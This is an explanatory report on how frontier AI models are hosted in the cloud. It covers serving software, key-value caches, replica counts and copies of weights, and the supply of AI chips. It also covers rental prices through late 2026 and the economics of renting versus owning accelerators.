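# Hosting frontier AI models in the cloud: chip supply, costs and the security of weights and APIs

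## What it takes to host a frontier model

A frontier AI model is a very large neural network that is among the most capable of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as frontier labs, train these models to write text and code, and then host them. Hosting a model means keeping it loaded on specialised computers and answering requests from people and programs. Customers rarely receive the model itself. They use it through an API (application programming interface), an internet address that their software sends questions to and gets replies from. Most frontier labs run at least partly in data centres owned by others.

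Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report from September 2025, shows some of what hosting a frontier model involves. Anthropic was then serving its Claude models to millions of users on three families of chips (Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's). Customers could reach Claude through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

A lab that hosts a model starts with a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable machines can run the model, but offering it as a service also requires serving software. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that the Chinese company Alibaba uses to serve about a hundred models. According to the paper, a newly released model typically comes with its weights, a configuration file, a reference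 implementation and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. These specify the computation but not how to run it for a great many people at once. Labs with closed models publish less about their own serving software, so the description below is based on Alibaba's, and details will differ for other labs.

### Accelerators and their memory

Labs run their models on accelerators, chips built for the matrix multiplications that make up most AI computation. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each accelerator has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to its processor, which can read it very fast. Google Cloud's documentation for a recent TPU, *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, lists 192 GiB of HBM per chip and a read speed of about 7.4 TB per second. At that rate, the chip could read all its memory in about 28 milliseconds.

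Memory speed matters because inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests, normally produces about one token at a time, and the accelerator reads weights from memory at every step. The link to the host computer's ordinary memory is much slower, so the serving software copies the weights into high-bandwidth memory at startup and keeps them there while the service runs, as Jain, Go and Mahajan explain in *CloakLM* (2026). They add that the weights sit in that memory unencrypted because decrypting them on every pass would slow the chip down too much.

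### One request from end to end

Suppose a company's coding tool sends a long file to a model and asks for a bug fix. The request travels over an encrypted connection to the API gateway, where requests enter the service. The gateway checks the customer's API key, a secret string that identifies the account. It also compares the customer's recent use with a rate limit and counts the tokens the lab will bill for. A bare chip comes with none of this. In CueCloud's *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs*, the founder of a small company that rents out accelerators lists what a customer still has to build after renting one, including encryption, keys, rate limits, a queue for waiting requests and monitoring.

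Rate limits also protect customers whose requests are already being processed. Guo and colleagues report that Alibaba's service overloaded when its scheduler admitted work without limit, because each extra request slowed the ones in progress. Alibaba now rejects some requests on arrival.

Frontier labs commonly put safety filters next. These are usually smaller models that screen the prompt, and may also screen the reply, for things the lab does not allow, such as help building a weapon. A filter can block a request or flag the account for review.

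A frontend program then turns the text into tokens and requests a destination from the scheduler. In Alibaba's system, the scheduler receives only the prompt's length and a set of cache keys, which are short labels that show whether a machine has recently processed the same opening text. It chooses a machine by weighing those labels against how busy each machine is, then returns its address, and the frontend sends the tokens directly to it.

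An inference server runs at that address. It loads the weights, groups waiting requests into batches and controls the accelerators. It handles the request in two phases. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt and compute intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, using the stored keys and values at each step and adding new ones to the store, called the key-value cache. Without this cache, the accelerators would have to process the entire text again for every new token.

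The frontend turns the new tokens back into text as they arrive and streams it to the customer. Guo and colleagues followed three applications at Alibaba for a week and found that the average wait for the first token stayed under 2 seconds and that each later token took under 20 milliseconds.

*SMetric* (2026), a paper on scheduling for AI agents, notes that a model keeps no state between requests. The coding tool therefore has to send the full history with every follow-up question. Serving systems keep the key-value cache for a while after a request ends so that they can reuse it if the next request begins with the same text. The match has to be exact, and one changed token prevents reuse of the cache for everything after it. In the Alibaba applications, the share of reused cache reached 80 to 90% at times.

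This is why the scheduler favors some machines over others that are otherwise identical, and why its mistakes can persist. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected more than average because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a follow-up tended to go to the same server as the request before it.

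### How much memory a model needs

The size of the weights and the size of the cache largely determine how many accelerators a model occupies. Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight), each stored in 8 bits, which is one byte. Its weights fill one trillion bytes, or 1 TB. An accelerator with 192 GB holds a little under a fifth of that:

1,000 GB ÷ 192 GB ≈ 5.2

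The weights take up about 1,000 GB, so they need at least six accelerators with 192 GB of memory each, which leaves only about 152 GB free. A single machine commonly has eight accelerators, with a total of 8 × 192 = 1,536 GB. That leaves about 536 GB for the key-value cache after the weights are loaded.

The number of conversations that fit in 536 GB depends on the model's design. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) reports that a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 9 GB of cache on DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 1 GB on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later-generation model from the same Chinese lab. One eight-accelerator machine could keep 59 conversations of that length in memory at once if the illustrative model used as much cache as V3.2, or 536 if it used as little as V4-Pro. The actual numbers would be somewhat lower, because the inference server also needs working memory.

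The cache is worth the space it takes up because rebuilding it is slow. Ray and colleagues estimate that eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators need about 15 seconds to recompute the 1 GB cache, while a 10-gigabit network link could deliver a saved copy in 0.8 seconds. Some systems therefore move older caches to ordinary memory or storage and fetch them when needed.

The memory needed for weights is harder to reduce. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token (about 49 billion of 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro), but the selection changes from token to token, so all of the weights have to be readily accessible. Engineers can save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the illustrative model would shrink to about 500 GB and fit on three accelerators.

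Real models are slightly larger than the multiplication suggests. Kimi K3, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Nvidia's page for it. At roughly 4 bits each, they should take up 1.4 TB, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured 1.56 TB when it downloaded the model. The difference affects which machine can hold the model, because a board with eight B200 accelerators has only 1.4 TB of memory in total, according to Nvidia's specifications. The newer B300 board has 2.1 TB and would leave about 540 GB for the cache. Closed models may be split across even more chips. Anthropic mentions in its 2025 report that it partitions its models across "tens of chips or more".

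### From one copy to thousands

A replica is a group of accelerators that holds a full set of weights and can answer requests by itself. *Shared KV Caching for Replicated 27B Inference* (2026) describes a minimal version of a replicated setup, with one gateway in front of two replicas of a 27-billion-parameter model. Each replica runs on a single GPU and does both prefill and decode. A frontier lab has the same arrangement with bigger replicas and far more of them.

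The arithmetic above allows a rough estimate of how many replicas a lab needs. Suppose a million people hold conversations of 100,000 tokens at the same moment, and the service keeps all of their caches in accelerator memory. At 536 conversations per replica, the lab needs about 1,900 replicas and 15,000 accelerators. At 59 per replica, it needs about 17,000 replicas and 136,000 accelerators. These figures are only illustrative, since most conversations are shorter, caches can be stored elsewhere while a user is reading, and chip speed also limits how many conversations a replica can serve. Still, it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which even ten replicas would serve millions of users.

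Every replica contains the complete weights. A lab can encrypt the stored file and use a key management service, which creates and protects the encryption keys, releases them to approved machines and logs each use. But a replica has to decrypt the weights before it can run them. A lab with one encrypted file may therefore also have hundreds or thousands of decrypted copies in working memory.

The number of copies depends partly on design. If a replica spans 64 accelerators of 192 GB instead of eight, it has more than 11,000 GB left for the cache after loading the same 1 TB of weights. If memory were the only limit, about 90 such replicas could hold the million conversations that required 1,900 eight-accelerator replicas. A lab whose replicas cover "tens of chips or more" has fewer copies than one might expect from its chip count, though each copy is spread across more hardware.

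The replicas also run in different locations. Anthropic says it uses several platforms for capacity and geographic reach, and when it announced a later agreement with Amazon, it said the deal would expand inference in Asia and Europe for its customers there. For reliability, Alibaba spreads the replicas of a service over several clusters and sites, so that a power or network failure in one building does not stop all of them.

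### What "cloud-native" adds

A model can run in a data centre without being cloud-native. A technician could set up one replica by installing the software by hand on eight particular machines and repairing any that broke, but this approach would not work for a thousand replicas.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the industry body that looks after many of the open-source tools in this field, defines "cloud native" by how software is built. According to CNCF's *Who we are*, cloud-native technologies help organisations run software that can grow with demand, whether on a public cloud, a private one or a mix of the two. Its examples include containers and declarative APIs. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run, so that it behaves the same on any suitable machine. With a declarative API, the operator describes the desired result (say, forty replicas of this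 container with eight accelerators each) and leaves the steps to software.

Orchestration software, of which Kubernetes is the best known, finds free machines, starts containers on them and replaces the ones that fail. At Alibaba it also adds replicas when customers wait too long for tokens and removes them when demand falls. Ordinary Kubernetes spreads traffic evenly over identical replicas, which works well for websites but poorly for language models, because two similar prompts may land on different replicas and each will then compute the same cache from scratch. *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026) describes an extension, llm-d, that sends each request to the replica best placed to answer it, taking into account the text each replica has cached.

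Frontier labs use these tools too. ZenML's *Scaling AI Training and Inference Infrastructure with GKE Dynamic Slicing on TPUs* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that joint work by Anthropic and Google on Google's Kubernetes service cut the time to set up a connected group of TPUs from 10–30 minutes to 20–60 seconds, and the time to recover from a failure from hours to minutes.

CNCF's definition of cloud-native includes private clouds, so a lab that owns every machine it uses can still be cloud-native. Renting and being cloud-native tend to go together because cloud-native software is easier to move between suppliers. Cloud-native hosting also changes who has power over the weights. A person once had to install the model on a machine, but now an account with sufficient rights over the orchestrator and the key management service can start another decrypted replica with a short instruction.

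### Training and inference clusters

Training places different demands on hardware than inference does. The accelerators in a training run all work on one set of weights and constantly exchange results, so labs want many chips of the same type, close together and connected by very fast links. Google Cloud's documentation describes pods of up to 9,216 TPUs with direct connections between neighbouring chips. Inference replicas exchange little data with one another, so a lab can put them wherever it finds suitable machines.

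Jain and colleagues, who propose scrambling the layout of weights in accelerator memory, write that weights change constantly during training and stay within a few tightly managed, fairly uniform clusters. Once training ends, the lab copies a fixed version to accelerators of several kinds, many of them rented and spread across regions, where it stays loaded for long periods and is used to answer millions of requests. The paper states this as background, without a survey of clusters to support it, but the description fits what Anthropic and Alibaba report about their own inference.

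Training and inference are less separate in practice than on paper. Google sells the same TPU for both, and the Kubernetes work with Anthropic also covered both. Inference is more scattered than training even at Anthropic, where it is the smaller job. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports an estimate that less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for research and development.

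### Four ways to arrange it

A lab that wants accelerators can rent machines, lease a dedicated facility or own one. It can also let a cloud company sell access to its model, which affects who deals with the customer more than who owns the facility. Many labs combine several of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who runs the site | Whose API the customer calls |
|---|---|---|---|
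| Renting machines | The compute provider | The compute provider | The lab's |
| Leasing a dedicated facility | A partner or landlord | The partner or the lab | The lab's |
| Owning a facility | The lab | The lab or its contractors | The lab's |
| Selling through a model marketplace | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company | The cloud company's |

A lab that rents takes capacity from a compute provider, which may be a hyperscaler, a neocloud or a rival lab. The hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out all kinds of computing. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda are younger and mainly rent out accelerators. In either case, according to Jain and colleagues, the lab controls the serving software, while the provider keeps physical control of the servers and the network between them. Forlini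 (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found several such deals in the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Anthropic rents from all three of those hyperscalers and also uses Nvidia GPUs that belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has built its own orchestration layer to distribute work across these different chips and suppliers.

With a dedicated facility, one lab uses a whole site, or a separate part of one, and has more say over how it is built and guarded. Forlini reports that Anthropic began signing agreements of this kind around the end of September 2026 under the name Anthropic Direct. Under the terms she describes, partners find the land and power, provide and manage the buildings, and lease the computing to Anthropic, although she also writes that Anthropic is setting up its own data centres. A lab that owns its facility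 has no landlord with a right to enter, but it still depends on chip makers, contractors and the electricity grid. The clearest example of such a lab is Google, which develops the Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres.

A model marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry, is a cloud service that sells access to models from several labs. Customers call the cloud company's API and pay through their existing cloud accounts. The division of work between lab and cloud company varies by marketplace, and the lab can end up maintaining several versions of its service. For example, Anthropic began to fix the routing error of August 2025 on 4 September. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but it was still being rolled out on Bedrock when Anthropic published its report.

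## Why AI chips are scarce and who gets them

Whether a lab rents, leases or owns its data centres, it needs accelerators, and these have been scarce for most of the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A factory makes the processors on silicon wafers, a packaging plant joins each processor to its memory, and a server maker builds the result into a machine. A data centre then provides space, cooling and electricity. The slowest of these stages limits how many accelerators come into use, and which stage is slowest has changed over time.

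| Stage | Main suppliers | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC | Capacity to spare | Very tight | Main limit |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel | Main limit | Very tight | Tight |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Also a limit | Tightening | Close behind wafers |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Dell, Supermicro and others | Not the main limit, but prices high | Not the main limit | Not the main limit, but prices high |
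| Data centres and power | Cloud companies, developers, utilities | Not the main limit | A limit for some projects | A limit for some projects |

### Wafers

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors in nearly all leading accelerators, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In 2023, weak demand for PCs and phones left idle more than 30% of TSMC's capacity on the process family that Nvidia used, according to *AI Capacity Constraints*, a report from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them until the later stages of production could catch up.

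In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the supply of wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, was one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, and perhaps the biggest. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their newest accelerators to N3 at about the same time. TSMC had not prepared for this, and its capital spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and PCs.

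Shifting some of the phone makers' share to AI would not help very much. By the same estimates, moving a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Google TPUs, if there were enough memory and packaging capacity. Either would add less than a tenth to the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected the industry to ship that year, in a forecast quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

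TSMC cannot expand quickly because it has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before it can install equipment. On the company's October 2026 call with investors, transcribed in 张's *台积电法说会*, chief executive C.C. Wei announced another N3 factory in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. Three other N3 factories, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, should start between early 2027 and 2028. Wei said that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its original target, but was making an exception because of demand.

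### Packaging and memory

An AI chip's processor and its high-bandwidth memory have to sit within millimetres of each other. TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), mounts them side by side on a thin slice of silicon that wires them together. Patel and colleagues called CoWoS "the real bottleneck" of 2023, with memory also in short supply. That July, Nvidia's H100 was sold out until early 2024. The slump in phones and PCs did not free any CoWoS capacity, because AI chips already used most of it.

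By October 2025, wafers and packaging were both in very short supply, according to VectorShift's *2025 Q3 summary* of an earlier TSMC investor call. Accounts of 2026 differ. In March, Chiam and colleagues described packaging as limited but easing. Other companies, such as ASE and Amkor, could do some of the work, Intel offered an alternative method, and TSMC had no reason to build more packaging lines than its wafers could fill. But in July, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still short in September.

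These accounts may be compatible, because packaging lines can run full even when a wafer shortage means that another line would add few accelerators. Wei was also responding to competition from Intel's packaging, which gave him a reason to stress customer demand for TSMC's.

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and in 2023 SK Hynix had over 95% of the market for the type used in most H100s. Chiam and colleagues expected memory to become the next major limit after wafers. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the newest generation may take nearly four times as much. Newer accelerators also need more high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips carry 50% more than the original Blackwells.

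Memory makers used to favour high-bandwidth memory because it had better profit margins than ordinary memory. Ordinary memory then became so expensive that this advantage disappeared, at least for 2026. Chiam and colleagues think accelerator companies will probably have to pay more to get extra high-bandwidth memory in 2027.

### Servers, buildings and power

Server assembly can pass on shortages from earlier stages, though it has not been the main limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 server makers responded to rising memory prices by raising their own prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators could no longer expect a good return and delayed or cancelled new clusters. New Blackwell installations that went ahead had to wait until June or July.

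Developers can build data centres about as fast as TSMC can add a factory. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction with satellite images and permits. Power can take longer where a site needs new transmission lines or power stations. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 intended to build and run their own off-grid power supply, while others planned to combine grid power with some on-site generation.

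Chiam and colleagues list data centre power among the constraints that came before the silicon shortage of 2026. Power now seems to be a smaller constraint than chips overall, though it can still delay a particular site. TSMC sends staff to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States, and Wei said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. He had an interest in reassuring investors, but TSMC would also lose money if it built factories for chips that its customers had no power to run.

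### How suppliers choose their customers

A chip factory has to be planned years before it earns anything, so TSMC favours customers who can commit early to large orders. It plans capacity with its customers and with their customers, which include the cloud companies. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" that put AI ahead of consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips are larger and sell for more, and the AI labs' commitments let TSMC see demand several years ahead. Nvidia and Apple still have the largest allocations, according to Chen's supply-chain sources, while Amazon has recently secured more N3 capacity for its own chips.

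The largest cloud companies have benefited most from this system. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so they can have chips made by TSMC as well as buy them from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* attributes over 60% of all AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's.

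Neoclouds emerged to serve customers who could not get enough computing capacity from the hyperscalers. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* counts more than 100 of them worldwide, of which 10 to 15 operate at meaningful scale in the United States. A neocloud can start quickly because it does not have to build the many other services of a general cloud. Chip makers wanted more buyers and more competition among those buyers, so they gave neoclouds preferential access to chips, helped with financing and sometimes agreed to rent capacity from them.

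Neoclouds have widened access to AI chips less than one might expect from how many there are. McKinsey reports that some earn over half their revenue from one or two customers. According to SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers often lease a neocloud's capacity and resell it to an AI lab. Neoclouds prefer one large, long lease to dozens of small ones because they can plan around the income and borrow against it. TSMC prefers large advance orders for much the same reason.

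### What a newcomer could rent

A lab with money but no long-standing order had few choices in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 older Nvidia GPUs, a very small cluster by frontier-lab standards, half the providers it asked were sold out. Customers competed to pay $14 an hour for a single B200 on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon sells spare cloud capacity. Buyers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

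Large clusters were available mainly on leases of four or five years. SemiAnalysis puts a typical deal at 50 or 100 megawatts (MW) or more, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. AI labs signed most of these leases. Smaller labs usually rented for one to three years, but many had begun to sign for longer and to pay over 20% in advance. A young company that could not predict its needs five years ahead had to choose between leasing too much capacity and getting none.

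Conditions for buyers improved late in the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on SemiAnalysis data, said in early December that buyers could reserve up to 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. A cluster of that size is useful for a new lab, though the biggest labs sign deals for larger ones.

Chip rental prices show how abruptly the market turned in 2026. The prices in the table come from different sources and cover different kinds of deal, so they give only a rough history.

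| Date | Chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | $3.00 | List price | McKinsey |
| 2025 | H100 | $2.00 | List price | McKinsey |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | B200 | $3.82 | Private deals | Compute Desk |
| Late November 2026 | B200 | $9.07 | Completed deals | Ornn |

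H100 rents rose by almost 40% in five months. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. The B200 figures come from Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* and from Ornn, a company that tracks completed rental deals. Ornn's figure appears in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a Chinese financial news story. The two companies may measure rents differently, but that probably doesn't explain all of the increase of more than 100% in B200 rents. List prices are a poor guide to what people pay. In April, B200s cost 27% less in private deals than their listed rate, according to Compute Desk.

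### Shortage as API customers see it

API users do not pay these rents directly, and a shortage may not raise the prices they pay. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's prices per token fell by nearly half. A lab short of accelerators can ration them without raising prices, for example by lowering rate limits, capping prompt length or delaying a new feature.

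In 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI lacked the GPUs to deploy models that handled more than text, or to raise the maximum prompt from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by $6 billion in February 2026 alone, and Chiam and colleagues believe it would have grown more if the company had had more computing power.

Providers of on-demand GPUs seldom change their posted prices, so in a shortage rental customers see the same prices but can't get machines. SemiAnalysis therefore bases its rental index on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions. The survey is good evidence that accelerators were scarce, but it does not measure how often API customers hit rate limits.

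### How fast supply is growing

The shortage has persisted even though supply has grown very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown could be temporary, until Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

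Google's chips account for some of the recent growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the quarter before, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are also faster.

Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total computing power grew 2.6-fold. On these figures, each unit of computing power could do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, mostly because of newer chips. Counting chips, or even measuring their total computing power, therefore understates how quickly the supply of AI services has grown.

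Demand from the leading labs has grown faster than the supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of this growth may reflect higher prices. But if two of the largest buyers increase their budgets faster than total supply grows, they must either take a larger share of the supply or pay higher prices.

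The largest data centres have reached the size of a city's power demand. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put three sites at the top in November:

- New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware.
- SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 946 MW.
- OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, with about 824 MW.

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so it is uncertain which of the two sites will be larger. The ranking may also depend on the measure used. In another report from November, which compared computing capacity, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre.

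Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling about every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### Falling rents in late 2026

In November 2026 some investors began to fear a glut. On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown", starting with SpaceX. According to Parekh, SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. SpaceX was offering these for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market rate.

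Other rents were falling too. By late November, Ornn's index for the B300 was 24% below its October peak, and the indexes for the H200 and B200 were 16% and 9% below their November peaks. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% drop in contract rents for the B300 and GB300 during November. For most of these contracts, this was the first monthly fall since its records began.

New US export rules added to the worry by stopping Chinese AI companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and using them remotely. As a result, about 300 MW of capacity once leased to foreign customers is available to new tenants, according to 凤凰网's account of SemiAnalysis' data. At the ratio of chips to power that SemiAnalysis uses for large leases, 300 MW would run about 144,000 GB300s. That is a lot for the short-lease market, but less than a third of the capacity at New Carlisle alone.

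The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that some AI startups are quietly trying to sublet servers they had leased. This is weak evidence of a glut, because SemiAnalysis had also heard of customers subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, when accelerators were hardest to find. A company may sublet because it has too much capacity or because rents have risen enough to make subletting profitable.

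The market so far lacks the signs of a general glut, which would be low or falling rents for clusters of every size and suppliers cutting their plans. By late November, B200 rents on Ornn's index had lost less than a quarter of their rise since August and were still far above their August level. SpaceX's old price of about $15 had been higher than even the B300's peak on the same index, so its cut mainly brought small customers' rents down to what Anthropic and Google already paid. TSMC was still adding N3 factories in October.

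A change of chip generation explains part of what happened. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* estimates that Blackwell chips can now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation, which includes the H200, did a year earlier. A lab could therefore give up its H200s and still increase its total capacity. Anthropic's spending on computing was rising fast, so this is a more likely reason for its decision than a lack of work for the chips. But rents fell more for the B300, the newest of the three chips, than for the H200, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the move to newer chips were the main cause. Some buyers may be waiting for Rubin, but in that case the B200's rent should have fallen further than it did.

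A mismatch between the lease lengths on offer and those customers wanted fits the evidence better. For most of 2026, nearly all new accelerators went into contracts of up to five years, so customers who wanted shorter leases competed for very little capacity. Short leases are now easier to find. Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 MW online, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building as much as 3,000 MW and plans to offer short leases too. SemiAnalysis therefore interprets the November fall as a sign that the market has started to work again, with more deals and more realistic prices, and sees no weakening of demand.

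EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports a similar argument from SpaceX's Elon Musk, who said that rents were falling for clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer while some larger, tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive. SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk benefits if people believe him, but the company is also a customer. According to 凤凰网, it was urgently looking for GB300s to run its own Grok models, but only ones that were already switched on. It was also trying to rent out 50,000 H200s, so a spare accelerator of one kind evidently does not always meet the need for another.

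A glut could still develop in 2027. JPMorgan forecast in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise by 43% in 2027, to 23.3 million, and SpaceX is building before it has tenants. But Chiam and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for another two years. Rents for large, tightly connected clusters would be the best early sign of which forecast is closer, because frontier labs need those clusters most. In early December, the main evidence that those rents were still rising was a claim by Musk.

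## Renting against owning: costs, contracts and borrowed money

A lab that pays these rents could buy accelerators instead. An owner pays for a machine whether it is busy or idle, while a customer who rents by the hour pays only for the hours used. Owning is therefore cheaper for a lab that keeps its machines busy enough. The dividing line is the break-even utilisation:

break-even utilisation = yearly cost of owning ÷ (8,760 × hourly rent)

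There are 8,760 hours in a year, and utilisation is the share of them in which the lab needs the machine.

Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network, and the lab borrows that sum for five years at 10% interest. The yearly repayment is

$50,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $13,190

Power, space and repairs add perhaps $4,000, for a total of $17,190 a year. Renting at $3 an hour costs $26,280 for a full year, so owning is cheaper if the lab needs the accelerator more than about 65% of the time.

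These figures are illustrative, but some real ones from 2026 can replace them. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that Anthropic began renting about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.27 per GPU-hour. Ornn put B200 rents in late November at $9.07 per GPU-hour. The table changes one assumption at a time.

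| Assumption changed | Yearly cost of owning | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None ($3 rent, 10% interest, five years) | $17,190 | 65% |
| Interest of 5.75% | $15,790 | 60% |
| Accelerator worthless after three years | $24,110 | 92% |
| Rent of $5.27 | $17,190 | 37% |
| Rent of $9.07 | $17,190 | 22% |

The rent and the accelerator's useful life matter much more than the interest rate. Newer accelerators may well cost more than $50,000, but at a rent of $5.27 and 80% utilisation, owning is cheaper than renting unless the purchase price exceeds about $125,000.

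Frontier labs get most of their capacity under contracts that charge for every hour, used or not. Utilisation therefore doesn't affect the comparison with owning, since idle hours cost the lab money either way. In the first example, owning costs $17,190 ÷ 8,760 = $1.96 per hour, so a fixed lease is cheaper only below that price. A supplier that can borrow at 5% would have costs of about $1.77 per hour and could offer a lease below $1.96 at a small profit, but it has little reason to do so in a shortage. On price alone, labs should have been buying accelerators in 2026, but most were still renting.

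### What the formula leaves out

Renting a machine that is already running is faster than waiting for a new one. Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The SpaceX deal was much faster. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would take all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, and the capacity came into use during May and June. A lab that is turning customers away may do better to pay more for an accelerator now than to wait until next year for a cheaper one.

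Accelerators also lose value when better ones appear, which is why the three-year row in the table is so unfavourable to owners. A renter on a short lease can leave that loss to the owner, as Anthropic is doing with SpaceX's H200s.

Demand is also hard to predict. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for two Anthropic products, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised the company in 2026. The break-even formula still applies if utilisation is taken as the probability that the lab will need one more accelerator. With short-term rents at $5.27, it would pay to commit to that accelerator if the probability were above 37%.

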